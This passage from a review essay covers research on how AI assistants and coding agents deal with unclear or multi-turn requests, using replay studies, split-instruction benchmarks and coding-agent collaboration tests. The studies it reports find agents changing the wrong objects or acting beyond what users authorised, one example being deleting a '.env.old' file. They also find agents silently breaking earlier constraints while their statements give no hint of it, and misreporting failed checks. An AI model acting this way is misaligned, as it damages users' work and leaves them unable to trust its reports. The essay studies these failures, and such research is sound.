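The starting rate is lower than the 63 per cent for the full collection. The absence of longer conversations explains only part of the difference, because at least about 57 per cent of all single-turn conversations failed, judging by the published totals. Another possible reason is that a disproportionate number of the 2,000 conversations came from GPT-4, as the paper's label for the original answers suggests, whereas most of WildChat came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison between old and new answers is still fair, because both respond to the same requests.

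If 94 per cent of the failures had persisted, the rate would have fallen only to about 39 per cent. The forecast was a very poor guide to how often newer models would fail, at least for single requests. However, the forecast and the replay measured different things. Opus 4.6 looked only at failed conversations and predicted whether the behaviour behind each failure would continue. The replay also covers requests that the old models had handled well, and counts how often the outcome was bad. A model can still guess but fail less often because its guesses are better.

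The forecast was also about greater capability alone, whereas the replay, like Queen and Zou's trend lines, can't separate greater capability from changes in post-training. The replayed requests also differ from the forecast's cases, which deliberately included many conversations where the assistant kept repeating itself, a failure that takes several turns to appear.

The finding that failures remain invisible adds little, because no user was there to react to the new answers and almost any failure in the replay had to be invisible. The stable mix of patterns is also weak evidence, because some patterns can hardly occur in one exchange and a walkaway requires only that the user doesn't reply. Potts and Sudhof's follow-up offers better evidence about the mix. It applied the same labels to real conversations up to July 2025, when the newest model in the collection was GPT-4.1-mini. The mix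 resembled that of the older sample, but the follow-up pools early and late conversations, and some of the early ones came from that sample.

### Guessing less and adding more

The signals from the first stage come closer to measuring conduct than the failure rate does. Potts and Sudhof compare how often these signals appear in the original and new answers. For Sonnet 4.6, three of them changed as follows.

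| Signal | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% | −45% |
| Silent assumptions | 15.8% | 10.0% | −37% |
| Over-delivery | 17.2% | 27.9% | +62% |

A model answers without clarifying when it goes ahead with an unclear request, makes a silent assumption when it fills a gap without telling the user, and over-delivers when it adds material the user didn't ask for. Over 2,000 requests, these rates amount to about 360 fewer answers that skipped a needed clarification, 116 fewer that made a silent assumption and 214 more that over-delivered.

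In the original answers, failure to clarify was slightly less common than failure overall. In Sonnet 4.6's answers, it was more than twice as common as failure overall, so more than half of the answers with this tag must have been successes, even if every failure also had it. The tag therefore marks a habit of guessing instead of asking, which is not always a conversational failure. The habit declined by less than half while failures declined by more than three-quarters. This suggests that the newer model guessed less often, which is a change in conduct, and that its guesses did less damage, which looks more like greater capability.

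Alternatively, the judge may have missed some of the damage. For example, a newer model could answer the teacher's request with 75 excellent words for primary-school science teachers when the group taught secondary-school history. A judge given only the request could not detect the mistake. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes 194 conversations in which users rated the model and added a note on the outcome. The model failed in 23 per cent of them, and the researchers could recognise most of these failures only by reading the conversation alongside the user's note. The most common failure was answering a different question from the one the user had intended. WildChat contains no such notes, so the judge in the replay probably counted some answers as successes that would not have met the user's needs.

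The rise in over-delivery is harder to interpret. Extra material in a chat takes time to read, but it may be useful and can even replace a clarifying question. A model that answered the landlord's request with both a renewal offer and a notice to leave would have dealt with the ambiguity, but a strict reader could still tag the answer as over-delivery. If Sonnet 4.6 often did this, over-delivery rose partly because the model handled unclear requests better. If it mostly added unwanted tips and background, users would have a new problem in place of the old one.

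The three models that tagged the signals also often disagreed about them. Kappa was 0.21 for answering without clarifying, 0.20 for silent assumptions and 0.10 for over-delivery, where zero means agreement no better than chance. Random disagreement would tend to blur a real difference between old and new answers, and would be unlikely to create a false one across 2,000 requests. A shared bias could, for example if all three models tended to tag long answers as over-delivery and Sonnet 4.6 wrote longer answers. The directions of change are therefore more believable than their sizes, and the rise in over-delivery is the least certain of the three changes.

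### What one answer leaves out

The replay stops after one answer, so it leaves out the part of a conversation in which a user discovers that something is wrong. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website in spring 2026, using an automated system that reported only grouped results. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for those with the highest stakes, compared with about 2.5 in WildChat. Nearly half of the Claude.ai conversations contained friction, defined as anything that slows the user's progress. Friction is broader than failure and includes vague requests and useful rounds of clarification. In 42 per cent of the conversations with friction, the user and the model both contributed to it, as when a user left something out and the model then misread the request. The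 replay can capture the start of such a sequence, but it cannot show whether the newer models would have repaired the misunderstanding or made it worse.

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction. This is consistent with the finding that most failures are invisible, because Shao and colleagues began with conversations that showed signs of trouble, and a fluent wrong answer may leave none. They also studied a different population on a different service, with much longer conversations. Potts and Sudhof report in their follow-up that skilled users are more likely to react when something goes wrong.

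The requests are two or three years old, and people may now ask for different things. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024 and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much, because newcomers behaved differently from those who had joined earlier. So even if WildChat's original users still wrote the same requests today, those requests would be a poor guide to what everyone else now asks. WildChat is also public, and researchers have used it to train models and build benchmarks, so the newer models' training data may include some of these requests.

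The largest doubt about the replay is whether the models can reliably judge their own answers. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably find failures in WildChat because it is far more capable than the models that wrote the old answers. It has no such advantage in the replay, where Opus 4.6 labelled its own answers, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tagged signals in theirs. A model that gets a fact wrong in an answer may make the same mistake when judging it, and so mark the answer as correct.

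This could exaggerate the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the judge caught every failure in the old answers but only half of those in the new ones, a reported rate of 10 per cent would mean a true rate of 20 per cent, still less than half the original 41.7 per cent. To erase the improvement, the judge would have to miss more than three-quarters of the newer models' failures while catching all of the older ones. That is hard to believe for questions that published figures can settle, like the one about murders in Baltimore and Chicago, but easier to believe for the landlord's letter, because only the landlord knows which letter was wanted.

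## The same task given at once and given over several turns

Potts and Sudhof avoided simulated users, but Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) use one in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, though they leave it little to improvise. They take tasks with known answers, cut each instruction into pieces and have the simulated user send one piece per message. The model ends up with the same information as when it gets the whole instruction at once, so a lower score must come from how the information arrives. They first released the results in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named the paper one of its outstanding papers in April 2026.

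### Cutting up an instruction

One of the original instructions is a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. The answer is five hours. The split version first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting, one at a time. A model that has received everything except the melting will probably answer three hours, which fits the information so far but is wrong for the full problem.

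Laban and colleagues used a language model to split each instruction into pieces and rewrite them as chat messages. The first piece states the overall goal, and the others must make sense in any order. They then recombined the pieces into a single message and discarded any instruction whose average score in this form was below 80 per cent of its score in the original wording. They checked and edited the remaining instructions by hand.

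GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole instruction and chooses the piece that best fits the last reply from the model being tested, such as one that answers the model's question. The tested model isn't told in advance that the instruction will be incomplete. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out, and its best attempt counts. This rule favours the split version, because a model that receives everything in one message has only one attempt. In a manual check, simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2 per cent of conversations.

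The roughly 600 instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Answers to the first four are marked right or wrong, while captions and summaries are scored from 0 to 100. Fifteen models from eight developers attempted each instruction ten times in each of three main conditions, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The strongest models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

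Laban and colleagues tested two further conditions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only. The table shows GPT-4o's average on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Condition | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a final message that rejects the earlier answers and lists every piece | 76.6 |
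| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| Split | One piece per message | 59.1 |

Rewording the instruction did little harm, since scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95 per cent of those for the original instruction across all 15 models. In the recap and snowball conditions, the last message also contains every piece, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with recap and 26 points lower with snowball than in the concatenated condition. Something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the scores, because the model can't have forgotten information that the user has just repeated.

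### Good runs and bad runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten runs of the same conversation can end in ten different ways. For N runs with scores S₁ to S_N, Laban and colleagues calculate three measures:

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is average performance. A is aptitude, the model's performance in its best runs. U is unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. All three are calculated for each instruction and then averaged over instructions.

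Suppose a model summarises the same documents ten times in each condition.

| Condition | Ten scores, in order | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 60, 60, 70, 80, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 78 | 90 | 30 |
| Split | 25, 25, 40, 50, 55, 60, 75, 80, 85, 85 | 58 | 85 | 60 |

The best summaries are nearly as good as before, so aptitude barely changes. The average falls by 20 points because the bad runs are much worse, which doubles the unreliability.

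The real results followed a similar pattern. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly lose reliability rather than ability. A model that succeeds in some runs can do the task, but on tasks marked right or wrong, the measures exaggerate the contrast between the two changes. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, A is 100 and U is 0. If it solves the problem in only six, A is still 100 but U rises to 100, and even two successes out of ten would leave A at 100. Four of the six tasks are marked this way, so on those tasks almost any fall from a near-perfect success rate will look like a loss of reliability, whatever caused it.

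Reducing the randomness doesn't solve the problem. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability (U) fell from 18 to 3 when it received everything at once, but remained at about 30 when the task was split over several turns. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Stronger models lost about as much

Models scored 39 per cent lower on average when the instruction was split over several turns than when it was given all at once. In the preprint, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave this number in the abstract and the results, but wrote 35 per cent in the caption of the first figure. The published version has 39 per cent in all three places, and the relative losses in the results table average 39 per cent, so the 35 appears to be a mistake. The introduction to both versions also describes a fall from 90 to 65, but the average score over all models and tasks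 fell from about 67 to 40.

Greater capability did little to reduce the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, kept 64.5 per cent of its score, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, kept 62.5 per cent. Gemini was still the better choice, averaging 47 on the split tasks to Llama's 25. The two models that lost the most were both weak, but the rest showed no clear trend. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64 and 61 per cent, so thinking for longer didn't help either. Their replies were about a third longer than those of other models, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions.

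The drop in scores varied widely across the six tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84 per cent of its score on Python functions but only 35 per cent on tool calls. In an extra test on translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no drop, because each message brought new sentences that they could translate without revising the others. Giving a task over several turns seems to lower scores only when each new message changes the whole answer.

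Splitting a task over even two turns can make a model less reliable. For a set of more complicated instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 when each was split into two pieces, and to 71 when each was split into eight.

### How an early guess takes hold

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to guesses the model makes early in the conversation. It uses them to fill the gaps in a vague opening message and offers a complete solution. When the user adds a requirement, the model patches that solution instead of starting again, so some of the wrong guesses remain.

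On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 31 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Some of that gap would exist even if early guesses did no lasting harm. A model that answers later can use more of the instruction. Also, a correct answer ends the conversation, so successful first attempts may fall near the end for that reason alone.

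The length of the solutions is better evidence of leftover guesses. Final answers in split conversations were 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to the full instruction, depending on the task. Even correct programs from split conversations were on average 27 per cent longer than correct programs written from the full instruction.

Models also neglected the middle of conversations. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20 per cent of the citations were to the last batch and only 8 per cent each to the second and third. More capable models typically neglected the middle less. The problem looks more like a limit of skill than the habit of answering too soon.

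Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions, warning that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. GPT-4o's average score rose only from 59 to 60; it gained seven points on Python functions and lost six on tool calls. Permission to ask is a weak instruction, though, and the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have done better if told to hold back its answer until the user had finished.

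### Measurements on newer models

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the four right-or-wrong tasks. They also put the pieces in a logical order, since a random order might confuse a model for reasons unrelated to conversation. The last column shows the results when another model rewrote the conversation as a single request.

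| Model | Full | Split | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 91 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2 lost 47 per cent of its score, more than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which lost 38 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model lost 36 per cent.

The most recent results are somewhat better. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models on all six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and the small model Qwen3-14B 22.4. Luna's loss was about 30 per cent smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok scored highest on full instructions but lost more than Luna.

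These point losses are not comparable with the earlier ones, because this experiment scored only the last answer and ran each conversation once at the lowest randomness setting. GPT-4o lost 19 points here and 28 in the original experiment. Compared with older models in the same study, the newer ones range from somewhat better to worse. The Decoder's comparison also shows a modest gain, much smaller than the one Potts and Sudhof found on single requests. None of these multi-turn studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so current frontier models could do better.

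### Missing intent or misleading history

Liu and colleagues argue that the models lack information about the user, not ability. They divide success into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

P(correct answer) = Σ P(correct answer given intent) × P(intent given conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. If we ignore answers that are right despite a misreading, a model that solves 95 per cent of clearly stated tasks but understands what the user wants 60 per cent of the time will succeed in 57 per cent of cases. On this account, a larger model raises the first percentage but can't raise the second, because the user has left out the necessary information. The model can only get better at guessing what an average user would want. Liu and colleagues also defend the early guess as reasonable, since training rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive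 ones.

They cite the earlier results as support, describing a constant loss of about 60 per cent across models. But models kept about 60 per cent of their score, so the loss was nearer 40 per cent. The argument also applies only to the early messages. By the end of a split conversation the user has left nothing out, and models do well when they receive the same pieces as a list.

In the rewriting experiment, a mediator model placed between the user and the assistant turned the conversation into one complete request. It followed a few rules that another model had derived by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions. This recovered 57 to 62 per cent of the performance lost when the task was given over several turns. The mediator worked from the same conversation as the assistant, so the conversation must have contained most of what the assistant needed. A more capable assistant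 might learn to do the rewriting itself, which weakens the claim that scale can't help.

A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. One of the mediator's rules was to collect details from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies, so the mediator may have helped as much by discarding the assistant's guesses as by understanding the user. The rules also came from the same benchmark, where the simulated users all behave in much the same way, and real users would be harder to interpret.

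Li and colleagues directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instruction. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies raised scores by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the single word, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversations.

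The average effect is small, but there are large effects in both directions. Tool calls improved by 22 points, but Python functions got 13 points worse, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points overall. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 51 per cent of the failed conversations into successes and 15 per cent of the successful ones into failures. Earlier replies can contain bad guesses, but they can also contain useful work, or questions without which a user's "yes" means little.

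Li and colleagues took 237 conversations where splitting the task had clearly hurt the result and replaced the replies one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements made no difference. The harmful replies did not cluster near the end. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the sample consisted of bad results. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

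Both explanations therefore have some support. Models carry their own mistakes forward, but removing all their replies recovers much less of the lost performance on average than a good restatement of what the user wants. Restatement is more useful to developers because it can help the model without deleting its useful work.

### How often models ask

A model could avoid many of these guesses by asking a question. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured how often assistants do this in WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat and MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label several kinds of grounding act. A clarification resolves something unclear, such as whether the user wants a story or a plan for one. A follow-up builds on something already understood and asks for more. A repair corrects a misunderstanding.

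In the two collections with AI assistants, models clarified in 2 per cent of their turns and humans in 6 per cent, and models were about one-sixteenth as likely to make follow-up requests. However, the humans in this comparison were users, whose role differs from an assistant's. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, they also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns. The gap in follow-up requests is more convincing evidence of a difference between models and humans, because MultiWOZ users made only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

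Other signs suggest the AI assistants needed to ask more questions. Users corrected misunderstandings in 18 per cent of their turns with AI and 3 per cent with human assistants, though the tasks also differed. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, and the human assistants did so in 5 per cent.

Users who had just signalled a failure of understanding were also more likely to signal another. In WildChat, the chance of such a signal was 12 per cent at the start, but 30 per cent if the previous turn had contained one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. This fits with models getting lost and failing to recover, but it would also happen if some requests were harder than others or some users were quicker to complain.

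Shaikh and colleagues then built Rifts, a benchmark of about 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. Depending on the request, a model has to clarify, follow up or just answer. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23 per cent, worse than the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They responded correctly to 96 per cent of the requests that needed only an answer, but to only 2 per cent of the others. When a separate forecasting model told Llama 3.1 8B when to ask and which kind of question to use, its score rose to 54 per cent. So even a small model could ask when prompted, but it lacked the tendency or the judgement to do so unprompted. Preference training may be partly responsible, since *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, 2024) found that it reduced grounding acts.

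### The cost of asking too much

Rifts scores may overstate how often models fail to ask a question when they should. The forecasting model chose the requests by predicting how users would continue, but its predictions were only somewhat better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing). Rifts treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, but many users would prefer a list of common causes to a question about their symptoms.

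Suppose 20 out of 100 requests are unclear enough to need a question, and each question takes the user half a minute to answer. An assistant that always asks takes up 50 minutes of the user's time, which is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would waste more than two and a half minutes. An assistant that asks only about the unclear requests takes up ten minutes, which is worthwhile if a wrong guess would waste more than 30 seconds. The benefit depends on recognising which requests are unclear, and a general increase in questions could easily make the assistant worse.

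Shaikh and colleagues warn that questions may also lead users to disclose sensitive information without meaning to. Liu and colleagues point out that users usually expect an immediate, provisional answer rather than repeated requests for clarification. The split-instruction experiment largely doesn't account for this preference. Its simulated user accepts any number of questions and reveals the next piece anyway, so a model could do well by saying "go on" until the end. A real user who had already said everything would find that maddening. Training can reward restraint more selectively. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward both correct answers and holding back.

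When work is quick and easy to undo, a model can offer a draft instead of asking a question. If Jay's friend hears "three hours, assuming none of them melt", he can correct the assumption in a few words. This works only if the model states its guess and drops it when the user corrects it. The longer programs and the recap results suggest that the models of 2025 often failed to drop their guesses.

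## Coding agents working alone and working with a user

An agent that runs commands may change a user's files before anyone has read its guess about what the user wants, whereas a chat assistant can offer a draft and wait for a correction. Coding agents are also a good test of whether competent agents treat users well, because researchers can check the finished work with a program and separately examine how the agent treated the user. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did both for 101 tasks on the command line, the text interface for running programs and managing files. Each agent did every task in two versions, one in which it worked alone with complete instructions and one in which a simulated user supplied the details gradually, changed some of them and decided what to authorise.

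### A scripted user with six tests

The tasks range from cleaning data and repairing servers to writing games and spreadsheets. Both versions of each task have the same starting files, goal and program to check the result.

In the version with a user, the opening message deliberately leaves out part of the specification, which the script divides into about 16 pieces. The simulated user, played by the model GLM-5.3, provides a piece when the agent asks for it or plainly needs it. The script also contains six probes, which are situations that test a particular behaviour. The simulated user must quote the key wording of each probe exactly, without hinting at the right reaction, and may not approve any choice that the script doesn't cover. It isn't supposed to end the conversation until it has delivered every piece and every probe.

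In Liu and colleagues' example, the agent finds and protects a secret that the test designers planted. In the same task, it relies on a claim it hasn't verified and so drops a feature that the user required. The checking program examines only the final state of the computer. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then works through a checklist for each probe, so it can credit the agent for protecting the secret and still fail it for relying on the unverified claim. If the agent's account conflicts with the state of the files, the state of the files takes precedence.

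The benchmark, RealCLI, sorts these situations into five dimensions of collaboration.

| Dimension | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The plan fails because of an error | Update the plan and tell the user |
| Steerability | An early message contains a constraint that later work could break | Keep to the constraint |
| Observation and recovery | A command reports success but changes nothing | Check the result and notice |
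| Trust calibration | A check has failed and the user asks whether everything passed | Report the failure |
| Safety and risk awareness | The user approved one dangerous command earlier | Not treat that as approval for the next |

### From checklists to a score

Task success, R, is the share of tasks that pass the checking program. Collaboration quality, S, takes more steps. An agent passes a scenario in a particular task only if it satisfies every applicable item on the checklist. It then earns 1 for the scenario if it passes in at least 75 per cent of the tasks where the scenario comes up, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues average these ones and zeros within 22 narrower skills, average the skills within each dimension, and take the mean of the five dimensions as S. The joint score is

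J = R × S

The table shows this for a weak and a strong collaborator. Codex is OpenAI's harness for coding agents, and Terminus-2 is a research harness that works with any model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 58.5% | 65.4% |
| Success with the user (R) | 49.5% | 62.4% |
| Understandability | 48% | 85% |
| Steerability | 20% | 40% |
| Observation and recovery | 11% | 89% |
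| Trust calibration | 7% | 43% |
| Safety and risk awareness | 0% | 43% |
| Collaboration quality (S) | 17.1% | 60.2% |
| Joint score (J) | 8.5% | 37.6% |

Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 58.5 to 8.5 as a loss of 50 points. Only nine of those points are a measured decline in task success. The rest comes from multiplying by S, which lowers the score of any agent whose collaboration is less than perfect.

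The 75 per cent threshold can also turn a small difference in pass rates into a large difference in S. Each scenario appears in an average of about 12 tasks. An agent that passed nine out of 12 in every scenario would have an S of 100 per cent, while one that passed eight out of 12 would have an S of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero for safety therefore means it didn't reach the threshold in any of the 13 safety scenarios, though it may still have acted safely in many of its runs.

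The best overall average is given as 49.2 per cent in the abstract but 52.7 per cent in the introduction. The results table supports 49.2, which is the mean of nine scores for Claude Opus 5 (success working alone, success working with the user, and J, in each of three harnesses). Because this average mixes capability and conduct, the separate scores are more useful here.

### Finished work, failed collaboration

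Among the interactive runs that passed the checking program, 91.0 per cent failed at least one collaboration scenario. This figure doesn't depend on the 75 per cent threshold, but it depends on how many scenarios each run contains. If a run has six scenarios and their results are independent, an agent that passes each one two-thirds of the time will fail at least one scenario in about 91 per cent of runs. So the typical successful run was mostly cooperative, with one or two lapses that the checking program couldn't detect.

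Agents lapsed much more often in some situations than in others. They passed 98.8 per cent of scenarios in which the user changed the requirements several times and the final result had to follow the latest version. They passed only 54.4 per cent of those in which they had to keep an earlier constraint, and 29.3 per cent of those with conflicting instructions, where they should have pointed out the conflict instead of silently choosing a side. They updated their plan after an obstacle in 80.2 per cent of cases but recognised an expansion of the task in only 51.7 per cent.

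These agents could revise their work on request, but they often failed to compare the latest request with what the user had said before. When an agent broke an earlier constraint, the fault appeared in the finished work 91.3 per cent of the time. In over half of those cases where the judge also checked what the agent said about the constraint, it found nothing wrong with the agent's statements, so a user who read only the conversation would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

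Better memory could solve some of the problems with earlier constraints, but an agent can have two conflicting instructions in its context and still choose one without asking. A low pass rate can't show whether the agent missed the conflict or noticed it and didn't ask. Rerunning the scenarios with a general instruction to raise contradictions would help to separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this.

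### What the user changed

In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the 11 models completed 46.8 per cent of tasks with the user and 47.4 per cent alone. In 17.9 per cent of the matched attempts, the model failed alone but succeeded with the user, and in 18.5 per cent the reverse happened. Liu and colleagues conclude that the user's participation changes which tasks succeed.

Some of those outcomes would have changed without a user, because agents often get different results when they repeat a task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, ran seven models twice on each of 109 coding tasks under the same conditions. If p is the overall success rate and q is the share of tasks in which both runs succeed, the share with one success and one failure is

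2 × (p − q)

For Claude Opus 4.8, with p at 63 per cent and q at 52 per cent, that comes to 22 per cent. Across the seven models it ranges from 20 to 38 per cent. RealCLI's figure of about 36 per cent is near the top of that range, so the user probably had some effect. But much of the reshuffling may be ordinary variation.

For the same reason, small gains and losses by individual agents mean little. Liu and colleagues say they averaged three runs, yet almost all their success rates are whole multiples of 1/101, which is what one run per task would produce. If they ran each task only once, a change would need to be roughly 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Qwen3.8 Max gained 15.7 points in Codex and Kimi K3 gained 11.9 in Terminus-2. None of the other 31 combinations of model and harness changed by that much. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to asking for clarification and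 incorporating corrections.

### Whether success predicts collaboration

The paper's abstract describes task effectiveness as diverging sharply from collaboration quality, but the published scores still show a loose relationship between them. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that S rises perfectly linearly with task success, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Harness | S and success with the user | S and success alone |
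|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Terminus-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Codex | 0.80 | 0.32 |

With only 11 models, a correlation below about 0.6 could easily be due to chance. The Codex row for Tencent's model Hy3 also contains an error, since its scores don't multiply to the published J. Without Hy3, the Codex correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.17.

An agent's success when working with a user predicts its collaboration score better than its success when working alone, perhaps because the first two are scored from the same conversations. For example, an agent that forgets a constraint may fail both the checklist and the final check. Success when working alone is closer to capability in the strict sense, and its link to S is moderate in Claude Code and uncertain elsewhere.

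Models of similar ability can also behave very differently. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 45.5, 46.5 and 47.5 per cent of tasks with the user, but their S was 14.7, 25.9 and 41.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's very low safety scores fit OpenAI's diagnosis that it interprets instructions too permissively. Conduct can improve from one generation to the next, as Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 13 to 21 points in every harness. These results suggest that conduct depends on a developer's training as well as on general capability. The Claude scores carry a small caveat, because the judge was Opus 4.8 and models tend to favour their own writing. However, about a third of the checklist items rely at least partly on the state of the computer, and Opus 4.8 gave itself only middling scores.

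### The same model in another harness

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an S of 53.5 per cent in Claude Code, 43.1 in Codex and 14.6 in Terminus-2. Its task success with the user varied much less, at 57.4, 62.4 and 54.5 per cent. Its score for observation and recovery was 78 in Claude Code but 11 in Terminus-2, and its safety score was 60 in Claude Code but zero in Terminus-2. The threshold may exaggerate these differences, but its scores on all five dimensions were lower in Terminus-2.

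Terminus-2 doesn't make every model behave badly. Claude Opus 5 had its highest S there, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14.7 and 19.1 in all three harnesses. The effect depends on the combination of model and harness, so a single conduct score for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be misleading without the name of the harness.

Another experiment, using a simpler measure, found the same dependence. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents unclear instructions and counted how often they asked a question. The small OpenAI model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in its own harness and in 10.5 per cent in the open-source harness OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after describing a plan or a trial run, without finishing the task or asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit tool for questioning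 the user, though they didn't test this by adding or removing one. The rate also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent of runs in OpenCode and 44.5 per cent in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent.

Measured capability also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the harness handled a long session. One version passed the whole conversation to the model. The other shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With little room for text and a limit of eight minutes, the second version produced 72 complete solutions out of 169, compared with 43 for the first. With ample room, the two performed about equally on two of the three benchmarks. When models are compared, a difference in harness can therefore look like a difference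 in competence or conduct.

### Guessing which object the user meant

RealCLI covers many kinds of lapse, whereas Ji and colleagues concentrate on whether the agent stays within what the user authorised. They built 69 small maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or silencing an alert, most of them based on documented incidents or on how particular tools behave. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, which differed in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The environment and the correct action were the same across all versions of a task, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording.

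Agents crossed a boundary, by changing the wrong object or doing more than necessary, in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. They often stopped without acting, so the share of all runs was lower, at 27 to 46 per cent. The abstract mistakenly gives the higher range as the share of all runs.

An unclear target hurt performance the most. Actions were correct and within bounds 67.9 per cent of the time when the instruction identified the object uniquely, but only 8.6 per cent of the time when several objects fitted the description. In the latter case, three-quarters of the actions affected something the user hadn't meant. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the possible damage barely changed how often they acted, from 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained to 64.0 per cent when it could spread.

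DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success, 36.8 per cent, and also the highest rate of overstepping, 46.3 per cent. Both rates were high because it acted in 83 per cent of its runs. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first. But the models are older or smaller than current frontier models, and five combinations of model and harness are too few to show a trend with capability.

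*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies a similar problem using harmless requests, and also treats the risk as a matter of authorisation, not capability. In one example, three of four agents destroyed a file called ".env.old", much like the spreadsheets with "old" in their names. The paper also identifies a problem in designing such tests. If the prompt lists what the agent may touch, the agent only has to match the list instead of working out the limits for itself.

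### Software projects with a demanding user

Average task success in RealCLI barely changed when a user took part. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *SWE-INTERACT*, for which they chose 75 programming tasks with layered requirements. They modelled their simulated user on a common type in real coding sessions, an experienced developer who starts with a vague request and then corrects details one at a time. This user can also inspect the agent's files.

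| Model | Success alone | Success with the user | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
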